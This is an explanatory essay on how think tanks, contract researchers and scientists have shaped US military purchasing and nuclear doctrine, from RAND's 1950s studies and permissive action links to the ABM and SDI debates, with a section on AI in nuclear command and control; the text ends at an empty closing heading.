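# How outside experts and think tanks influence military AI purchasing and nuclear doctrine

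## Who outside experts are and how their influence can be traced

Governments get much of their advice about weapons from people who do not work for them. In the United States, contract researchers, university scientists, think tanks, campaign groups and advisory boards have argued since the 1940s over what the armed forces should buy and when a president should use nuclear weapons. Computers became part of that argument early because the first American air-defence and missile-warning networks depended on them. With artificial intelligence (AI), the argument now also covers software that picks targets and software that helps leaders judge whether a nuclear attack is under way.

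It is much harder to show that a warning caused a change of policy than to find one that came shortly before it. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of nuclear command systems by a former Pentagon space adviser, gives several reasons why the United States began work on missile warning in the 1950s: the Soviet nuclear tests of 1949 and 1955, President Eisenhower's fear of a "nuclear Pearl Harbor", and the advice of the Technological Capabilities Panel, a group of scientists and engineers who urged better reconnaissance and warning in 1954 and 1955. The panel got the improvements it wanted, but Eisenhower already feared a surprise attack and the Soviet Union had just tested a hydrogen bomb, so he might well have built the radars without the panel's advice. Judging such a case requires knowing who the outsiders were, which decision they wanted, and who had the power to make it.

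### The outsiders and what they offer

The RAND Corporation is the best-known contract research centre. It began in 1946 as a project of the Army Air Forces, and the Pentagon still pays for much of its defence work. Clients of such centres clear the staff to see secret data, so their analysis can cover details that other outsiders never see. In the 1950s, studies by Albert Wohlstetter, a logician at RAND, led to two reports on the vulnerability of bombers and missiles, as Adler (1992) recounts in *The emergence of cooperation*. But these centres depend on their clients, who usually have a large say in the question and can keep the answer secret.

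Independent think tanks choose more of their own research questions, within the limits of what foundations, governments and companies will fund, and they publish their findings. They can also bring together people who could not easily meet in an official capacity. For *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini 2023), the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, held confidential dialogues among experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. Think tanks also supply government staff. An analyst who writes about autonomous weapons while out of office may later draft the government's policy on them.

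Scientists' associations get their influence from technical authority. For example, people who had built the first atomic bombs founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945. Advocacy groups start from a goal and offer publicity, pressure from voters and sometimes ready-made text for a bill. They can make a legislator expect to gain or lose votes at home. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, a Cold War peace group, wanted far more radical change than the arms-control experts did, though Adler notes that it sometimes helped them.

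Advisory boards are unusual among outside experts because the government creates them and chooses their members, which gives those members a formal right to be heard. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser in the 1960s, later called the Technological Capabilities Panel's 1955 report "one of the most influential in the history of American nuclear policy". A more recent board, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, included draft legislation with its 2021 final report, which saved Congress some of the drafting work.

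These kinds of organisation overlap a good deal. The Federation of American Scientists now describes itself as a think tank. Its paper *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a one-day workshop that the federation held that February with money from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Thirty people came, including some from the executive branch and from Congress.

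### The decisions and who takes them

Outsiders who want to change American policy can aim at several decisions, and what helps with one may be useless for another.

| Decision | Who takes it | What an outsider can usefully bring |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear doctrine, including the Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of its nuclear policy and forces | The president, working from drafts by the defence secretary's office. Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, turns the guidance into war plans. | Analysis, and people who can join the drafting team |
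| The annual defence authorization act (NDAA), which sets defence policy and authorises programmes | The armed services committees of the House and Senate write it, both houses pass it, and the president signs it. | Draft clauses, testimony, publicity, pressure from voters |
| Internal directives, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons | The defence secretary or the deputy secretary, after offices across the Pentagon have commented on the draft | Workable definitions, and staff who know the subject |
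| Purchases and contract terms | The armed services and defence agencies set the requirements, and contracting officers sign with the supplier. | Test results and cost studies. A supplier can also refuse the terms. |

These decisions bind people to very different degrees. The NDAA authorises spending, but Congress provides the money in separate acts. Some of its clauses are only statements of policy, with no enforceable duty or penalty. In the act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Six months after that act passed, the Federation of American Scientists could find no agreed government guidance for judging a proposal to put AI into nuclear command. A directive binds the Pentagon until a later secretary rewrites it, which can be done without a vote. A contract can settle in practice a question that doctrine leaves vague.

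Outsiders also have no single office to lobby. The head of Strategic Command formally leads the modernisation of nuclear command systems, but Hays complains that other organisations still hold too many of the responsibilities. An outsider who persuades the commander may then have to persuade an Air Force programme office as well.

### From sensor to crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. The American system contains more than 200 separate programmes. It has to meet the conflicting demands that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and that nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. Hays explains the sequence with an imagined Russian first strike.

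Infrared satellites would probably detect the heat of the launches first. Ground radars would then look for the same missiles, because the system relies on independent kinds of sensor to catch false alarms. Officers assess the warning in a series of conference calls. If it becomes more credible, a missile attack conference links the president with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and Strategic Command. Intercontinental missiles may leave as little as 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and missiles from a nearby submarine may leave only a few.

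The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A military aide stays close by with a briefcase of war plans and communications equipment. The president proves his identity with codes from a card he carries, then chooses a prepared plan or an option that Strategic Command has adapted to the crisis. The Pentagon's command centre puts his choice into a short coded message and sends it by several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines.

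Missile, submarine and bomber crews check the message against sealed codes they already hold. Two people must confirm it and act together, so no one can launch a weapon alone. Most American weapons also have an electronic lock that needs its own code. Commanders can call back a bomber, but they cannot disable a land-based missile once it has left the silo.

### Where AI could enter

Software has been part of this chain from the start. Large computers processed radar data for American air defence in the 1950s, and by the 1970s warning satellites automatically detected the infrared signature of a missile plume. These programs followed rules that people had written. Saltini says such programs do well when inputs are predictable and less well in complex, uncertain situations. Machine learning systems derive their behaviour from data, and even the designers of recent large neural networks often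 cannot explain a particular output. Most of the current debate is about machine learning.

In early warning, AI could combine data from many sensors and help distinguish real missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight. Participants in the federation's workshop considered this one of the safer uses, at least for older, rule-based software. They were more worried about decision support, meaning software that sorts, summarises or recommends but does not order an action. Such a tool might predict how an adversary would respond to a given strike, but nobody has real data on how a nuclear war unfolds, and a president with ten minutes to decide cannot check the prediction. Some participants hoped that faster analysis would give leaders more time to think, while others expected it to speed up the whole crisis and leave them less time.

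Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, points out that AI good enough to track mobile launchers and submarines would make the country that owns them doubt its forces could survive a first strike, giving it a reason to shoot early. Shanahan is a retired lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first large AI project, Maven. Four of the five major nuclear powers have made political statements that humans should control the launch order itself. But a few outside experts want more automation in that decision. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2024 that America needs a "dead hand", an automatic system for retaliation.

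They also disagree about the facts. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3. According to the federation's background paper, published a few months earlier, the American military has used narrow AI tools for early warning for years. People define "AI" differently, which explains some of the disagreement but can't explain all of it. Shanahan's claim looks too strong, because he himself quotes the head of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton, promising the Senate in March 2025 to use AI and machine learning to speed up decision-making. In a longer extract that Hays prints, Cotton talks of adopting them into "the nuclear systems architecture".

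Shanahan is more persuasive about AI's indirect influence on nuclear decisions. An intelligence analyst might use a language model to prepare an assessment, or an image-recognition tool to count vehicles, and the result could influence what the president is told without anyone in the nuclear chain of command knowing that AI was involved. A rule against automated launch would not prevent this. An outsider who wanted to prevent it would have to pay attention to ordinary purchases of intelligence software, which few of the people involved think of as nuclear policy.

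### Four tests of influence

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. He argued that governments turn to such experts when they are uncertain, especially after a failure or a crisis, and that the experts keep their influence by taking positions inside the bureaucracy. In the same issue, Adler applied the idea to American arms controllers and traced the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences to their theories. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, separates these communities from advocacy networks, which act on shared values, and from companies, which act on self-interest. She argues that an epistemic community loses its authority if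 its aims come from anything other than its expertise, and she expects the most cohesive communities to have the most influence. Adler's case fits that expectation rather poorly, since he found that the arms controllers were an alliance of factions with common rivals, so it may be enough for experts to agree on the recommendation.

Haas called the methods for showing such influence "straightforward but painstaking". He wanted researchers to trace what the experts did and when, look for credible outcomes that their influence had ruled out, and consider other explanations. For weapons and nuclear doctrine, this means four tests: whether the experts' idea came before the decision, whether documents connect the two, whether a particular person carried the idea to decision-makers, and whether the decision would have been the same without the experts.

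Timing is the easiest test to apply and proves the least. To have caused a decision, a warning must have come before the officials made up their minds, which may have been long before the formal decision. Even a warning that came early enough may not have been the cause, because people warn about nuclear weapons constantly and almost any decision will follow some warning.

A documentary trace is stronger evidence. It might be a phrase, number or definition that passes from an outsider's paper into an official text, or a memo in which an official discusses the paper. Drafts are especially useful because they preserve what somebody later took out. Shanahan gives an example from the State Department's declaration on the military use of AI. The original draft asked governments to keep human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear use, but the published version does not mention nuclear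 weapons. A researcher cannot tell from the drafts who removed the sentence or why. Matching language also does not always come from the obvious source. This sentence closely follows one that the American, British and French governments had already used in 2022, so an advocacy group that found it in the draft would have been wrong to assume that officials had borrowed it from campaigners.

Influence is much easier to trace when a particular person carried the idea into government. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at MIT, was staff director of the Gaither study, a review of American defences that Eisenhower commissioned in 1957. The work convinced him that no defence effort, however large, could prevent enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. He took that belief to the President's Science Advisory Committee, where he began to work on disarmament. But leaders often appoint people who already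 agree with them, and in that case the appointment is a sign that the leader's mind had changed before the adviser arrived.

The hardest test is working out what would have happened without the experts, and most claims of influence are made without it. Haas recommends comparing countries and organisations where the experts were active with others where they were not, and comparing the years before and after their involvement. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and most of them keep their records closed. Smaller comparisons can still help, such as checking whether the Pentagon had already asked for the money, or whether another service with the same problem but no outside advice did the same thing. For the 1950s warning radars, a budget plan from before the panel first met would be more informative than praise for its report.

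The people involved often give unreliable accounts of who influenced a decision. Groups claim credit because their donors and members want to see results. Officials deny outside influence because a decision looks better as their own judgement than as a concession to campaigners, although they will cite an outside study that supports what they already meant to do, and sometimes they have paid for it. The State Department's arms-control bureau funded the project behind Saltini's study. If American diplomats took up one of her recommendations, the idea could have begun with her, with the bureau, or in conversation between them. Cross describes relations between governments and expert communities as often "highly synergistic", which helps the experts but makes it hard to tell who persuaded whom.

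Secrecy makes outside influence on NC3 even harder to trace. Even the Pentagon's rules for certifying an NC3 system are classified. If a search for documents finds nothing, outside experts may have had no influence, or the memo that would prove it may still be classified.

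## RAND's safety studies and the locks on nuclear weapons

In the early 1950s the Air Force planned to fight a nuclear war largely from overseas airfields, because its medium bombers could not reach most Soviet targets from the United States without refuelling. The bombers would fly to those airfields in a crisis. In 1951 the Air Staff asked RAND some questions about this plan, and Albert Wohlstetter began working on them.

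In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) compared ways of basing the bombers that the Air Force expected to have between 1956 and 1961. They considered each base's distance from the targets, the best entry points through Soviet defences, the source of supplies, and the places from which the Soviet Union could attack. Bombers based near their targets needed less fuel and fewer tankers, but Soviet bombers could easily reach them and destroy them on the ground. After counting those losses, the team found it better to keep the bombers in the United States and use the overseas fields only for refuelling.

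The Air Force learned of the findings well before the full report came out. According to RAND, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the chief of staff, asked for faster work in 1952, and the team finished in 1953 and briefed the Air Staff and several commands. The Air Force then moved towards home bases and refuelling abroad. Historians disagree about how much Wohlstetter influenced this shift, because Strategic Air Command was already buying tankers and had the long-range B-52 on order. The study easily meets the tests of timing and documents. The evidence that it changed the decision is weaker, since the Air Force had raised the question itself and had already begun some of the necessary purchases.

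### A danger with no record

Fred Iklé, a sociologist at RAND, worried about the people who looked after American nuclear weapons, whereas Wohlstetter worried about a Soviet attack on them. Iklé recalled much later that the weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that a lone airman might sometimes have had access to one, in a passage reproduced in Isegoria's blog post *Nuclear Explosion*. He took up the problem with a statistician, Albert Madansky, and a psychiatrist, Gerald Aronson, in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (1958).

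No nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident or without orders, but that didn't prove that the risk was negligible. None has gone off that way since, though Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* points out that there have been many accidents and close calls.

Suppose crews have handled weapons *n* times without a detonation, and each handling has the same unknown probability *p* of causing one. If *p* were as high as 3/*n*, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no detonations. So 10,000 safe handlings can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, a probability of about 1 in 3,300 per handling. At that rate, another 10,000 handlings would very probably cause a detonation.

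Madansky preferred a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior belief about *p* and revises it with evidence. The simplest prior treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* safe handlings, the probability that the next *m* will also be safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), or about one half when *m* equals *n*. This estimate is much too pessimistic for a bomb, because engineers know something about the wiring and would not start from that prior. But anyone who isn't certain that *p* is zero must accept that the probability of having no accidents falls as the number of handlings grows.

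The military was about to handle nuclear weapons much more often, and the weapons were changing too. Older bombs had a nuclear capsule that the crew could keep separate until it was needed. Fully assembled "sealed-pit" weapons began to enter the stockpile in 1957, and at about the same time Strategic Air Command began keeping some of its bombers armed, fuelled and ready to take off. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes the combination as a drastic change in the nature of weapon safety. Stevens spent his career working on weapon safety at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons. The clean safety record therefore came mostly from older types of weapons, kept in calmer conditions.

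Even the record of smaller accidents was poor. When Carl Carlson, a Sandia engineer, reviewed them in the late 1950s, he found little data, no precise understanding of what had happened, and no channel for telling the designers about future accidents. In a 1957 report on how much risk was tolerable, Sandia assumed that the expected number of American deaths per year from accidental detonations could equal the number from hurricanes, tornadoes and earthquakes. Hellman is careful not to endorse this assumption in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*.

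None of this arithmetic handles sabotage very well, because a saboteur looks for the weak point, so there is no steady *p* to estimate. An Air Force safety group had recognized the problem in January 1958, nine months before Iklé's memorandum. It reported that anyone who knew a warhead's circuits could detonate it at full yield with some basic equipment and a little time, and concluded that the guards were the main protection.

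Iklé also proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of sensors that would keep a warhead inert until they detected the conditions of real use. Stevens calls Iklé's proposed lock "perhaps the first conceptualization" of the devices that followed. He also credits Iklé's work with helping to establish the screening of people who handle nuclear weapons, now called the Human Reliability Program.

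### From a switch to a presidential order

Sandia was already building environmental sensing devices, switches that close only under conditions such as the acceleration of a missile launch, so a technician handling the wiring on the ground can't complete the circuit. Iklé visited Sandia during this period and looked at the hardware. The armed services were less enthusiastic. An Army officer objected that the switches might interfere with his own agency's equipment, and Air Force officers resented the nickname "goofproofers", which they took as a criticism of their crews.

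A sensor of this kind is useless in a demolition charge, because soldiers carry the charge to a bridge and leave it there, and that journey is the same in war and peace. Don Wilkes, another Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. These pulses could replace the launch that the sensor would otherwise detect. Two colleagues described the switch to Harold Agnew, head of the weapons division at Los Alamos, in a routine briefing in 1960.

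Agnew then toured NATO bases in Europe in November and December 1960 as scientific adviser to members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear weapons. American warheads sat on allied aircraft and missiles at these bases. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads, and the visitors were alarmed by what they saw. Representative Chet Holifield told colleagues in February 1961 that at the Jupiter missile sites in Italy, the Italians had only to hit the American officer "with a blackjack and they have got his key" (National Security Archive, *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)*, 2013).

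Agnew saw that Wilkes's switch could solve the committee's problem. If Americans held the code, an ally who seized the weapon could not use it. Holifield gave this account in a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) with General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He had feared unstable governments, Communist infiltration and a "Colonel's Revolt". The committee recommended electronic locks to the president in early 1961, and the laboratories promised them quickly.

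The lock is a switch inside the weapon's case, in the circuit that arms the weapon. It normally stays open, so the arming signal cannot pass. To unlock the weapon, a crew connects a control box and enters the code, and the box sends the matching pulses, which close the switch. Closing the switch only removes one gap in the circuit, and the crew must still carry out all the usual steps to arm and fire the weapon. Crews had to enter the first model's code on the ground, before the weapon left for its target.

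Sandia insisted on keeping the lock separate from the switches that guard against accidents, because one device could not do both jobs well. An accident switch should close as late as possible, after launch, but the lock should close soon after a valid order arrives, or the weapon may not be ready in time.

The military did not want the locks. The Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Three top-secret committees studied the matter during 1961, and some concluded that good security was enough without new hardware. The services also disliked the name "prescribed action link" and got it changed to "permissive action link", or PAL. Meanwhile, Sandia's engineers repeatedly flew to Washington with about 25 pounds of demonstration equipment as hand luggage.

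President Kennedy and McGeorge Bundy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. Kennedy ordered the locks on 6 June 1962 in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), choosing one of several options that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out in May. The order covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, whether American or allied troops would fire it.

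This was more than the committee had wanted. Holifield complained to Lemnitzer in September that the administration meant to put locks on weapons "completely in our own hands", where the locks might only cause delay. Lemnitzer agreed, and warned that a hurried device could in effect disarm American forces if an enemy destroyed the headquarters that held the codes. Their objections did not stop the programme, and in March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* gave it top priority.

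### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the missiles that Strategic Air Command kept in silos in the United States. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, believed he had dealt with those separately. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes a column by Bruce Blair, who was a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s and later campaigned to take such missiles off high alert. Blair wrote that he told McNamara the locks were there, but Strategic Air Command had set them all to zero and every crew knew it. By Blair's account, McNamara answered that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

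In a 2014 document for Congress, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) cited the Air Force's own manuals in reply. The locks worked through a panel in the underground launch centre, with eight small wheels for the digits. The 1973 manual gives 00000000 as the normal setting. According to Blair, the launch checklist had no step for dialling in a real code in wartime, a possibility that the normal setting alone would not rule out. The crew turned a switch, and the panel supplied whatever the wheels showed.

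In 1977 Strategic Air Command installed new panels that required the crew to wait for a code in the launch order and dial it in. The revised checklist includes that step. According to the command's own history for that year, which Blair quotes, the old arrangement gave a launch centre an "independent launch capability", and removing the code from the centre would end it. This is hard to reconcile with the denial. Blair also points out that the Air Force's document pictures the new panel without mentioning that an older one had worked differently.

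There is less evidence for Blair's claim that Strategic Air Command chose the zeros to get around McNamara's safeguard. That motive would fit the military's general dislike of locks, but the manuals and the 1977 history show only how the panel worked, not why anyone chose the setting.

There is also some doubt about who got the codes changed. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Research Scholar Bruce Blair* credits Blair with helping to persuade the Air Force to change them, but Blair himself gave a different explanation in 2015. He said Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, and the remaining crews would need to sleep on duty. With one officer asleep, the rule that two people must watch each other no longer protected the missile, so the command needed a technical substitute.

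### What the locks owed to RAND

Iklé proposed a lock more than three years before Kennedy ordered one, early enough to have influenced the decision, but the documents offer less support for his influence. In Stevens's history, the coded switch grew out of Sandia's work on sensors, and Holifield credited Agnew. Iklé probably had some influence, since he visited Sandia, but the visit doesn't show that Wilkes or Agnew got the idea from him. Agnew and Wiesner took the idea to people with power.

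A Pentagon directive of June 1960 on weapon safety is better evidence of Iklé's influence. It required "positive measures" against deliberate arming or launch without proper orders, and Stevens thinks this surely reflected Iklé's main concern. But the Air Force safety group deserves some of the credit here too, since the directive drew largely on its practices.

The locks would probably have come without Iklé, since Sandia had the switch and Congress was worried about unauthorized use. But the worries differed somewhat. Iklé feared an American who lost his mind or disobeyed, while Holifield was concerned about foreign colonels and told Lemnitzer that he did not want the locks as a general "fail safe". Officials in the Kennedy administration considered both dangers, speaking of an ally seizing a weapon and also of "a psychotic attempt to fire one", which sounds much more like RAND.

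The Minuteman force offers a rough comparison. Its crews posed the danger Iklé had described, and the fix was as simple as a new panel. But no ally was involved, and no committee came back from a tour demanding action. If Blair is right about the panels, the missiles had no working lock until 1977, when Strategic Air Command had its own reasons to want one.

This suggests that the sponsor in Congress mattered most. Security clearance was necessary, because nobody could design a lock or find the gaps in custody without seeing secret information. But the Air Force's own safety group also had clearances, and it had settled for guards. The Joint Committee had more leverage. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 obliged the Pentagon to keep it "fully and currently informed", as Ramey explains in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, and a general could not easily ignore it. The committee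 also worked in secret. Holifield assured Lemnitzer that it had issued no news release and did not want the matter published.

The cheap fix mattered mainly because Agnew could offer a switch that already existed, while most advisers could have offered only a recommendation. Low cost had not been enough before. In the late 1950s Sandia redesigned the cockpit box used to arm nuclear bombs, because two simple switch movements could arm a bomb, but the services at first refused to pay for the new version. The NATO locks needed an extra $23.3 million, and Kennedy had the request put in the budget of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons, so the services did not have to pay.

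## Scientists and missile defence, from the ABM Treaty to Golden Dome

Opponents of missile defence have had a harder job than the engineers who flew to Washington in 1961 with a switch to show people, because they wanted officials to give up a weapon meant to save American cities. They helped to bring about the ABM Treaty in 1972 and had a mixed effect on President Reagan's missile defence programme in the 1980s. So far they have had little visible effect on President Trump's Golden Dome.

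An intercontinental missile burns its engines for three to five minutes. Its warheads then coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes and re-enter the atmosphere less than a minute before they hit. A defender can try to stop the missile or its warheads at any of these stages, but each has its own difficulty.

### Balloons and interceptors

In September 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a "thin" anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to protect American cities from the few missiles he expected China to build. He spent most of the speech explaining why a defence against the Soviet Union made no sense. But an election was coming, and President Johnson expected the Republicans to accuse him of leaving the country unprotected. Sentinel had two types of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan would attack incoming warheads in space, and the smaller Sprint would attack any that reached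 the atmosphere.

Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, and Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at wartime Los Alamos, attacked the plan in *Scientific American* in March 1968. Their main argument was about decoys. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, so that radar detects only balloons. If a missile releases one warhead and nine convincing decoys, the defender needs ten interceptors to be sure of firing at the warhead once. Balloons cost very little compared with interceptors. Putting several real warheads on each missile also increases the number of interceptors the defender needs.

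The Sprint interceptor waited for the atmosphere to strip away the decoy balloons, which left it only seconds to hit the warhead, and it could protect only a small area around its base. An attacker could target a different city or send more warheads than the base had interceptors.

The attacker also has the advantage of designing its missiles after seeing the defence. China had no intercontinental missiles in 1969, and Time's *The ABM* quotes Bethe's prediction that their deployment "will probably be determined by our ABM system". The United States was already hurrying to add decoys and other aids to its own missiles because the Soviet Union was putting interceptors around its cities, according to the *Report of the Task Force on Ballistic Missile Defense* (1966), from the Pentagon's own Defense Science Board. Unlike Garwin and Bethe, the task force thought America needed a defence of its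 own.

### The suburbs, the Senate and Moscow

Government science advisers had successfully opposed two earlier systems, Nike-Zeus and Nike-X, from the inside. This time the opponents went public and gained allies who cared little about decoys. Because Sprint had a short range, the Army had to put some nuclear-armed interceptors near the cities they protected. A researcher named Mack at the University of Washington wrote to local newspapers and city officials to find out where the sites would be. According to *Stopping Sentinel*, by early summer 1968 he could tell his congressman that at least seven of the first ten announced locations had proposed sites very close to population centres. Protests followed in suburbs from Boston to Seattle. In February 1969 the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, suspended the work, and in March President Nixon moved most of the system to the Air Force's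 Minuteman missile fields and renamed it Safeguard.

The move took away some of the scientists' best arguments, because a missile silo is much harder to destroy than a city and a defence that saves only some silos can still be useful. Bethe told a Senate subcommittee that he accepted using Sprint to protect Minuteman, though he and Jack Ruina, a former head of the Pentagon's research agency, still criticised Spartan, as Time reported. Other opponents then argued that Minuteman didn't need protection. George Rathjens of MIT calculated that a quarter of the missiles would survive a Soviet attack. Albert Wohlstetter, who had made his name at RAND with his bomber studies, put the figure at about 5% and complained to the Operations Research Society of America, which criticised the opponents' methods in 1971.

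The scientists had a weaker technical case in 1969 than in 1968, but they did far better in Congress. The Senate had comfortably rejected attempts to stop Sentinel. On 6 August 1969, it split 50–50 on an amendment to end all spending on Safeguard, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it. The suburban protests and anger over Vietnam probably explain why so many senators wanted to oppose the Pentagon. The scientists made it respectable to do so because senators could now cite Nobel laureates when they disagreed with generals.

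Some of them had also been trying to persuade Soviet scientists through the Pugwash Conferences, which had brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War since 1957. At the 1964 meeting in India, Ruina and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann explained to Soviet colleagues that missile defences could make both countries less safe by driving each to build more missiles to get through. The Soviet scientists were sceptical, and their government still disagreed three years later, when Premier Alexei Kosygin told Johnson and McNamara that defence was moral and attack was not. By the end of 1969, Soviet diplomats were negotiating limits on defences. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 banned space-based defences and allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each. The parties cut this to one site each in 1974.

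Adler argues that the arms-control experts made the ABM Treaty possible by working out the theory, taking it into the American government and teaching it to the Soviet side. There are other good explanations. Safeguard was expensive, and Nixon could not count on the Senate to let him finish it, but he could trade it for limits on Soviet missiles, whose numbers were increasing quickly. The Soviet Union had a poor system around Moscow and would probably have lost a race against a richer country with better computers.

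These interests explain why both governments wanted a deal. They explain less well why it restricted defences so tightly, since Kosygin had strongly opposed restricting them a few years earlier. Adler's account explains those restrictions and fits the timing. The evidence is weakest for Moscow, where Soviet scientists had certainly heard the argument at Pugwash but may not have persuaded the Politburo, which could have reached the same conclusion because its own interceptors worked poorly.

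The Army finished one Safeguard site, in North Dakota, and declared it fully operational on 28 September 1975. Within days the House of Representatives voted to close it.

### Parnas resigns

President Reagan revived the debate over missile defence in March 1983, when he asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, would use weapons in orbit to hit missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release decoys. Garwin and Bethe opposed this plan too. In *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (1984), written with Kurt Gottfried and Henry Kendall, they argued that it was unlikely ever to protect the whole country and would speed up the arms race.

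Computer scientists had a separate objection, which concerned the battle-management software. This software would detect the attack, track thousands of objects, pick out the warheads, assign a weapon to each and check whether the shot had worked. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office in charge, hired nine scientists at $1,000 a day to advise on it, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). One was David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for more than eight years on programs for military aircraft. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and explained his reasons in eight short essays.

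*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Most physical systems behave continuously, so a slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly further. An engineer who has tested the beam at two loads can be fairly sure how it will behave at the loads in between. A program has too many separate states for anyone to test every path through it, and one different digit can send it down a completely different path. Computer chips also have many states, but engineers build them from copies of small circuits that they can test fully. Software has no such repetition, so programmers find many of its errors by using it.

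He then listed the features of SDI that would make this worse.

The programmers could not know how Soviet warheads and decoys would look and move, so they had to make assumptions to write code that recognised a warhead and filtered out noise. The Soviet Union could change some of these characteristics on the day of battle.

The designers could not know which of the system's computers, sensors and links would still be working. Parnas had seen systems keep working after a failure only where the likely failures were known and independent of one another, the system had spare capacity, and a late answer did no lasting harm. None of these conditions held here. The software would have strict deadlines and an unpredictable workload, since the enemy would decide how many objects it had to track.

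No one could test the system realistically. Even a small change to an aircraft's software required ground tests and then flights in near-battle conditions, and errors still turned up in combat. Parnas knew of no large program that had gone into service without extensive testing of this kind.

Missile defence software would have to work the first time it was needed, because an attack would be over before anyone could find a fault. Military software usually becomes reliable because people repair it in the field. The armed services flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and computer trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

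The software would be the largest project of its kind ever attempted, and different teams would keep changing its parts. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might work perfectly the first time, but nobody could have good grounds for expecting it to, so a president could not safely give up nuclear deterrence. Parnas did not expect AI to solve the problem either. The AI programs of the time mostly copied rules of thumb from human experts, and their builders improved them by trial and error, which a missile defence would not allow.

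### The panel's answer

Some of Parnas's colleagues thought he had given up too soon on a system that nobody had designed yet. They finished their work as the Eastport Study Group, and their report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), thanks him and accepts much of his case. It calls battle management the "paramount" problem of strategic defence. The group also heard the contractors' designs and found them deficient, because the contractors had chosen the weapons and sensors first and assumed they could add the software later for less than 5% of the cost.

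The panel nevertheless thought the software was feasible if the designers simplified the job. The contractors wanted all the computers to share a single picture of every object in the sky, which would make them depend on one another. Eastport proposed dividing the satellites into small "battle groups" that could fight on their own and use information from other groups only when it was available. The groups might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the panel calculated that tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20%. If the groups were nearly independent, engineers could test a few and infer how the whole system would perform.

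They admitted that a full test would never be possible short of war, but replied that the same was true of America's own nuclear missiles. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 out of 20 tests, planners expect about 80% of those missiles to hit their targets in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't normally cause another's.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Battle groups running copies of the same program would share its errors, and a decoy that fooled one could fool them all. Parnas had warned about this kind of linked failure. Nuclear missiles also have an easier task, since they fly to fixed targets, while a defence has to respond to whatever the enemy has invented.

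But the Eastport panel was also describing a less ambitious system. Parnas had taken Reagan's goal literally and asked whether the country could rely on the defence instead of on deterrence. The panel did not expect the first versions to be nearly perfect. They only had to stop enough warheads to make a Soviet planner doubt that an attack would succeed, and an unreliable defence might do that. Parnas and the panel could both be right, since they were judging the defence against different goals.

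The panel's figures also showed how wasteful an orbiting defence would be. A weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5% of the Earth's surface at any moment. If the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only 2.5% of the weapons in orbit could fire at them during the boost phase. If it spread the launches over an area 2,000 kilometres long and 1,000 wide, the share would rise to about 10%.

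### How much the critics changed

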